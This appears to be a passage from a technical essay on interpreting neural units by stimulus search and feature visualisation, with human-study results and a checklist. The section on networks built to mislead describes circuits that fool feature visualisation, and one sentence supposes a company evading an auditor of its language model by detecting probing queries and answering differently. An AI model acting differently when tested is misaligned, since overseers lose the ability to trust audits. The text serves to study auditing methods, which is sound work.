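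Both kinds of patching require access to the system's internals, which a stimulus search does not provide. In a brain, silencing neurons with light comes closest to activation patching, but it sets their activity to zero instead of the value it would have had for another stimulus. *AtP* excludes such interventions from its definition because they can put the network in a state that never normally occurs. Even if someone could silence any chosen neuron, testing 10,000 of them with 20 presentations each would take about 14 hours.

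### What queries cannot reveal about weights and circuits

A chain of two connections shows why input search cannot replace weight gradients. Suppose the first connection multiplies the input by w and the second multiplies the result by v, so that f(x) = vwx. Queries reveal only the product vw. A network with w = 3 and v = 2 responds exactly like one with w = 1 and v = 6, because both compute 6x.

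The derivative of the response with respect to w is vx. At x = 1, it is 2 in the network with v = 2 and 6 in the network with v = 6. Strengthening the first connection by 0.1 would therefore raise the response by 0.2 in one network and 0.6 in the other, and the analyst could not have predicted which by testing inputs alone. Someone who can change the weights and rerun the network can estimate these derivatives from forward passes, as MeZO does. Fine-tuning a differentiable copy shows how the copy's behaviour changes, but the original may respond differently to the same training.

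The same problem affects explanations of how a network works. Let x₁ and x₂ be the brightness of the left and right halves of an image, and let r(z) = max(z, 0). Two different circuits can both compute the difference in brightness, |x₁ − x₂|:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | r(x₁ − x₂) + r(x₂ − x₁) | 2r(x₁ − x₂) + (x₂ − x₁) |
| Response to (3, 1) | 2 + 0 = 2 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
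| Response to (1, 3) | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Response to (3, 1) with r(x₁ − x₂) silenced | 0 | −2 |

Circuit A has one detector for a brighter left half and another for a brighter right half. Circuit B has only the first detector, at twice the strength, and corrects its output with a direct connection from the input. The two circuits give the same response to every image, so they have the same preferred stimuli, invariances and occlusion maps.

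Circuits A and B also have identical input gradients, so backpropagating to the pixels would not distinguish them either. Intervening on the shared detector does, as the last row shows. Backpropagating to that detector also works, because the derivative of the response with respect to the detector's output is 1 in circuit A and 2 in circuit B. The analyst needs access to internal parts here, and a more accurate input gradient cannot replace it.

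Input–output evidence can still rule out explanations. If someone proposes that the unit responds only when the left half is brighter, one query with (1, 3) disproves it. But a finite number of queries cannot fully determine even the function the network computes, because two networks can give the same output for every image the analyst showed and different outputs for an untested one.

The table compares the options, with presentation counts based on the examples above.

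| Question | With gradients | Without gradients | Cost without gradients | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does the response change around a peak? | Second derivatives | Images along chosen directions | 101 images for a two-dimensional map; about 86,000 presentations for 500 directions | Most directions and combinations |
| Which large changes does the unit tolerate? | Ascent on distance and response together | Stretch-and-Squeeze | Up to 25,000 queries per search | Images the generator cannot make |
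| Which parts of this image matter? | Saliency map from one backward pass | Occlusion or random masking | About 4,000 presentations for 196 patches | Detail finer than a patch |
| Which image regions go with a strong response? | Saliency through a fitted model | Regression onto another network's features | No new queries after a search | Separation of cause from correlation |
| Which internal parts matter? | Attribution patching: two forward passes and one backward pass | Activation patching | About 10,000 forward passes for 10,000 components | No accuracy, but it needs internal access |
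| How would changing the weights alter the response? | One backward pass | Changing the weights and rerunning | At least one forward pass per change tested | Not possible by changing inputs alone |
| Which circuit computes the response? | Derivatives with respect to internal parts, as a guide | Interventions on internal parts | Depends on the number of parts tested | Not possible by changing inputs alone |

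## Judging whether the stimulus found explains the unit

A search can miss the stimulus that excites the unit most, or find it and still leave the analyst with a wrong idea of what the unit responds to. Exact gradients help only with finding the stimulus, not with interpreting it. Researchers have tested how well images that strongly excite artificial units explain what those units respond to. They had full access to gradients, and the results are still discouraging for anyone who hopes to learn the same from queries.

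### Why an optimised image might show the cause

Olah argues in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* that everything in an optimised image is there because it raised the unit's response. If the image shows a complete dog's head with the eyes and ears in the right places, the unit must detect the whole head. A watermark would appear instead if that were what the unit responded to. Optimisation is especially useful when the analyst does not know which hypotheses to test, since it can reveal a feature that nobody had thought of.

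The argument fully applies only if the response alone shapes the image. Olah gives regularisation, the restrictions that analysts add to keep images readable, as an important caveat. An outline may be smooth because a penalty removed the rough one. Generators can also add content, as Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) note in *VITAL*, which is why comparing two generators was advised earlier. Stimulus search also lets in content by chance. When responses are noisy, the optimiser may keep a patch of colour only because it appeared in an image whose score was raised by noise, and nothing removes the patch later if it does not lower the response.

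Even content that raises the response can mislead if the unit has several unrelated preferences. Suppose a neuron fires 30 spikes for faces and 24 for wheels. A successful search returns a face, and the analyst calls the neuron a face detector, missing its response to wheels. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, list this among the criticisms of the method, then measure how much optimised images help people in practice.

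### Asking people to predict the response

Borowski and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a classifier trained on ImageNet. In each trial, a participant saw reference images that excited one unit very strongly or very weakly, and then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. One came from the photographs that excited the unit most and the other from those that excited it least, which made the task as easy as possible. The reference images were either photographs or images generated by gradient ascent.

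The ten participants in the main experiment chose correctly in 82% of trials with optimised images and 92% with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Photographs also did better in a second experiment with 23 people, which found no significant difference between experts and lay people. With only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for optimised images and 73% for photographs. Participants did not do significantly better on units that earlier researchers had picked as especially interpretable than on random ones, so the result did not depend on badly chosen units.

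Photographs had an advantage in this test because the images to be judged were also photographs. If a unit responds to dogs' ears, participants can pick the right image from the grass in the background, even though the grass has no effect on the unit. Borowski and colleagues chose photographs because people want to predict how networks respond to real inputs. The comparison is fair for that purpose, but it does not show whether participants understood what caused the response.

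Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), tested causal understanding more directly. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a unit and covered a square of 90 × 90 pixels in each, in one copy where this lowered the response most and in the other where it lowered the response least. Participants saw nine reference images and had to say which copy would excite the unit more. There were 50 online participants for each type of reference image.

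| Reference images | Correct: which photograph excites the unit more? | Correct: which covered photograph excites it more? |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 92% | 67% |
| Optimised images | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs and optimised images | not tested | 67% |
| Photographs blurred except for one patch | not tested | 66% |
| None | close to 50% | 60% |

If optimised images isolate the cause of a unit's response, they should have outperformed photographs in this second test, but they only did equally well. Someone who knew nothing about the unit could have scored 63% by always choosing the photograph whose main object was still visible.

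Accuracy was only 66% even when blurred photographs showed participants the most important part of each reference image, which suggests that the images were only part of the problem. People may find it hard to apply what they have learned about a unit to a new photograph, even when they know where to look. The two lead experimenters, who had designed the task, scored 69% with optimised images and 73% with photographs. An analyst who guesses which part of a preferred stimulus matters is doing much the same task, so it is safer to cover the part and measure the response.

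### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that an optimised image can be unrelated to a unit's normal behaviour. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 with a classifier that distinguishes photographs from the images that occur during gradient ascent. The circuit passes on the original unit's response if the input is classified as a photograph, and otherwise passes on the response of a decoy unit, which can be designed to respond most strongly to any picture, such as the *Mona Lisa*. The classifier was right 99.49% of the time, and the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

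They also built a version without a classifier in a different network, ResNet-50. It works because optimised images usually excite a unit far more than photographs do. The extra filters stay inactive until the response exceeds anything that a photograph produces, and then they determine the response. All 512 units in one layer had nearly identical preferred stimuli after the change, although they still responded differently to photographs, and the network's accuracy did not change.

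In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues produced false images by fine-tuning the network, without adding any parts to it. However, the photographs that most strongly activated the manipulated units still largely showed what those units actually responded to.

Ordinary networks show a milder version of the problem. Geirhos and colleagues optimised images for InceptionV1's output units, each of which represents a class, and compared the activity these images caused in earlier layers with the activity photographs caused. On their similarity scale, photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. In the first two thirds of the layers, the optimised images scored close to 0. In many of these layers, the activity caused by an optimised crocodile image was no more like the activity caused by photographs of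 crocodiles than that caused by photographs of flowers or pizza.

Some of this difference is expected, because an image that isolates the cause of a response leaves out the water and mud that photographs of crocodiles share. But it should still contain crocodile features, which should lead to some similarity. The finding therefore suggests that optimised images can produce a strong response by a different route through the network than photographs do.

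A preferred stimulus also does not show what the network uses the unit for. Geirhos and colleagues found that 2% to 4% of the units in three ResNets did not respond to any training photograph. The images they generated for some silent channels, which are groups of such units, looked just like those for active channels. Yet the network cannot be using these silent channels to classify its training photographs.

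### What the strongest stimulus leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the strongest and weakest stimuli say very little about a unit unless the analyst already knows a lot about it. Two simple units make the point. Both take two inputs between 0 and 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

g(x₁, x₂) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Both units give their highest response, 1, at (1, 1) and their lowest, 0, at (0, 0), so a perfect search would return the same two stimuli for both. But at (1, 0), f responds with 0.9 and g with 0.1. From those stimuli alone, the analyst cannot tell whether a unit's response to (1, 0) is closer to its maximum or its minimum.

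For neural networks in general, the proof shows that no method of interpreting the two stimuli can guarantee a better prediction than guessing halfway between the lowest and highest response. This result covers only the worst case, and the 82% accuracy in the first experiment shows that real units are often easier to predict. Geirhos and colleagues found some early evidence that people understand a unit better if its gradient keeps the same direction at the start of the ascent, as it would for a linear unit. The rank correlation between the change in direction and how well people understood the unit was −0.36.

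The proof also applies to stimulus search, because it does not depend on how the analyst found the strongest stimulus. The extra filters in ResNet-50 would probably make the result of a successful search misleading too. A search that goes as far beyond the best photographs as the one for the goldfish unit did would activate these filters, which respond to exactly such stimuli.

The circuit with the classifier might not make a stimulus search give misleading results. If the classifier labels a generator's images as photographs, the circuit passes on the original unit's responses, and the search moves towards images that activate that unit most strongly. Geirhos and colleagues did not test this. Even if it works, it would be weak protection, because someone who expected such a search could also train the classifier on generated images. A company could try to mislead an outside auditor of its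 language model in a similar way, by detecting long runs of similar queries and answering them differently.

A neuron may respond to unnatural images through a pathway that photographs do not activate. The experiments by Ponce and colleagues offer some reassurance, since the photographs most similar to the final images produced stronger responses than less similar ones. An optimised image needs this kind of test on natural images before anyone treats it as an explanation of the unit.

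### What newer methods improve

Optimised images are often hard to recognise, and VITAL is a method for making them clearer. It first measures how strongly each feature in several layers responds to reference photographs, taken either from one class or from those that excite the unit most. It then adjusts an image by gradient descent until it produces a similar spread of responses, rather than maximising the unit's response. For hidden units, it also weights each feature by its relevance to the unit, so that grass, for example, does not appear in the image for a unit that detects birds' beaks.

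Görgün and colleagues tested whether CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, could recognise the class from images made for ResNet-50's output units. It did so for 67% of VITAL's images, 13% of images from the 2023 method MACO, and 69% of real photographs. In a study with 58 people, VITAL's images matched the class names and reference photographs better than competing methods' images did, and people described them more accurately. The study's reported comparisons are with other generated images, so they do not show that VITAL helps people more than photographs do.

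The improvement also weakens Olah's argument. Content appears in a VITAL image because it was in the reference photographs and scored as relevant, not because it raised the unit's response. An analyst who can only query the network could not use VITAL, since it needs gradients and the activity of other units.

Other methods use diffusion models. *DEXTER* (2025) adjusts a text prompt by gradient ascent so that the image Stable Diffusion generates from it excites the chosen units. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that a prompt limits how much information about the unit can reach the image. For instance, a texture with no name is hard to describe in words.

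Zhou and colleagues suggest that analysts stop looking for a single best image and describe how the unit would change the mix of natural images. If p(x) is the probability of a natural image x and s(x) is the unit's response to it, they draw images with probability

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x))

where β sets how strongly the response counts. With β = 0.1 per spike, a photograph that produces 30 spikes gets e² ≈ 7.4 times as much weight as an equally common one that produces 10. They prove that, for a given average response, this choice stays as close as possible to natural images. Keeping only photographs above a threshold tends to collect images that barely pass it, and a small change in the threshold can replace many of them.

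Their procedure steers a diffusion model with the unit's activation, which normally requires gradients, but the formula doesn't need them. An analyst who has measured responses to 2,000 photographs can resample them using the formula's weights. For the neuron that prefers faces and also responds to wheels, the new set would contain both. The responses should be averages over several presentations, because the exponential greatly amplifies a count that is high by chance.

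A test in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) suits black boxes even better. A diffusion model generates pictures from a verbal description of what a unit detects, and the unit's responses to them are compared with its responses to other pictures. This needs only queries, and it tests the analyst's claim about the unit instead of how good the optimised image looks. It can still miss a description that is too broad. If the unit responds only to ears, pictures made from "a dog" will also excite it because they show ears.

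The field still has no standard score for comparing methods. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which applies feature visualisation to diffusion models, relies on visual comparison because researchers have not agreed on a measure of human interpretability.

### When the best response is only luck

The tests on artificial networks used units without response noise. A neuron's responses are noisy, so the analyst also has to check whether the winning image excites the neuron more than other images do. Suppose a neuron fires 20 spikes on average for every image, with Poisson noise, which gives a single count a standard deviation of about 4.5. The highest of 3,000 counts is 37 or 38 on average, so the best image appears to nearly double the response.

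Comparing the generated images with photographs makes the mistake more convincing. If the analyst shows 40 photographs once each, the highest spike count among them averages about 30. The generated images then seem better by seven or eight spikes only because there were more of them.

The remedy is to show the winning image again and ignore the count that made it the winner. Over 20 new presentations, the untuned neuron's average will be close to 20 spikes, with a standard error of 1. If the image really produces 30 spikes, the new average will be close to 30. Retesting the ten best images this way takes 200 presentations, or 50 seconds at four images per second. Picking the best of those ten averages brings back a little of the bias, about 1.5 spikes for the untuned neuron, so the reported figure should come from one more set of presentations.

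The average response to a whole generation does not have this problem if the program records a new response to every image in it. The optimiser created those images using earlier responses, and luck in those does not carry over to the new ones. A rising generation average, corrected for drift with reference images, is therefore better evidence of progress than a rising maximum.

### A checklist

| Check | What the analyst does | Sign of failure |
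|---|---|---|
| Fresh repeats | Shows the winning images about 20 more times each | The average falls back to the level of ordinary images |
| Several starts | Repeats the search from different codes | Final responses differ widely, or equally strong images have nothing obvious in common |
| New photographs | Shows photographs with and without the supposed feature | Both groups excite the unit equally, or the strongest photographs lack the feature |
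| Edits | Removes the feature from an image, and separately removes another part of the same size | The response hardly changes, or falls just as much when the other part is missing |
| Trial run | Applies the whole procedure to an artificial network | The procedure produces a clear description that later tests contradict |

Fresh repeats should come first, because the other checks are pointless if the response was due to chance. If searches from several starts end with widely different responses, at least some of them missed the strongest stimulus, and more queries or a better optimiser may help. If they find different images that excite the unit equally, the search may have worked well, but the unit either has several preferences or responds to something more abstract than any one image suggests. Blending the codes of two such images can help distinguish these cases, because a much weaker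 response to the blend suggests several preferences.

The analyst should choose the new photographs from the description alone, before seeing any responses to them. Photographs that produce a moderate response, say 70% of the maximum, are also worth looking at, because a weaker second preference may appear only there.

The analyst can use edited images to check their explanation with the test by Zimmermann and colleagues. They prepare 20 photographs, make two edited versions of each, and write down which version the explanation predicts will excite the unit more before measuring both. Someone who guesses gets 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. Presenting each version 20 times takes 800 presentations, or a little over three minutes. The explanation should predict a large difference between the two versions, because noise can reverse a small one.

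The trial run follows a proposal by Lindsay (2022) in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*. Neuroscientists can measure and change everything in an artificial network, so they can check whether their methods lead to correct conclusions. Developers of such methods usually test them on data whose answer they already know. Lindsay prefers trained networks that nobody yet understands, because an analyst who already knows the answer can reach it without the method's help. The analyst then tests a conclusion by checking whether it correctly predicts the results of further experiments.

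Lindsay grades the outcome on four levels. At the first, the method gives no interpretable result. At the second, it gives some intuition but nothing to act on. At the third, it suggests a specific experiment, and at the fourth, that experiment confirms the suggestion. A striking preferred stimulus on its own reaches the second or third level.

Both kinds of trial are useful for stimulus search. A unit with a known target image, like the dummy neurons that Ponce and colleagues built, is enough to check the optimiser. A classifier's output unit is a less certain case, because the class label may not fully describe what the unit responds to. Görgün and colleagues found that one of the units most relevant to the class "pineapple" seemed to respond to collections of fruit. After that, the analyst can run the complete procedure on a hidden unit, with realistic noise and no access to the network's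 internals, and commit to a description before testing it. Lindsay recommends deciding in advance which tests to run and reporting all of them, including those that found nothing, since a method that works on one unit in ten looks very good if only that unit's result is published.
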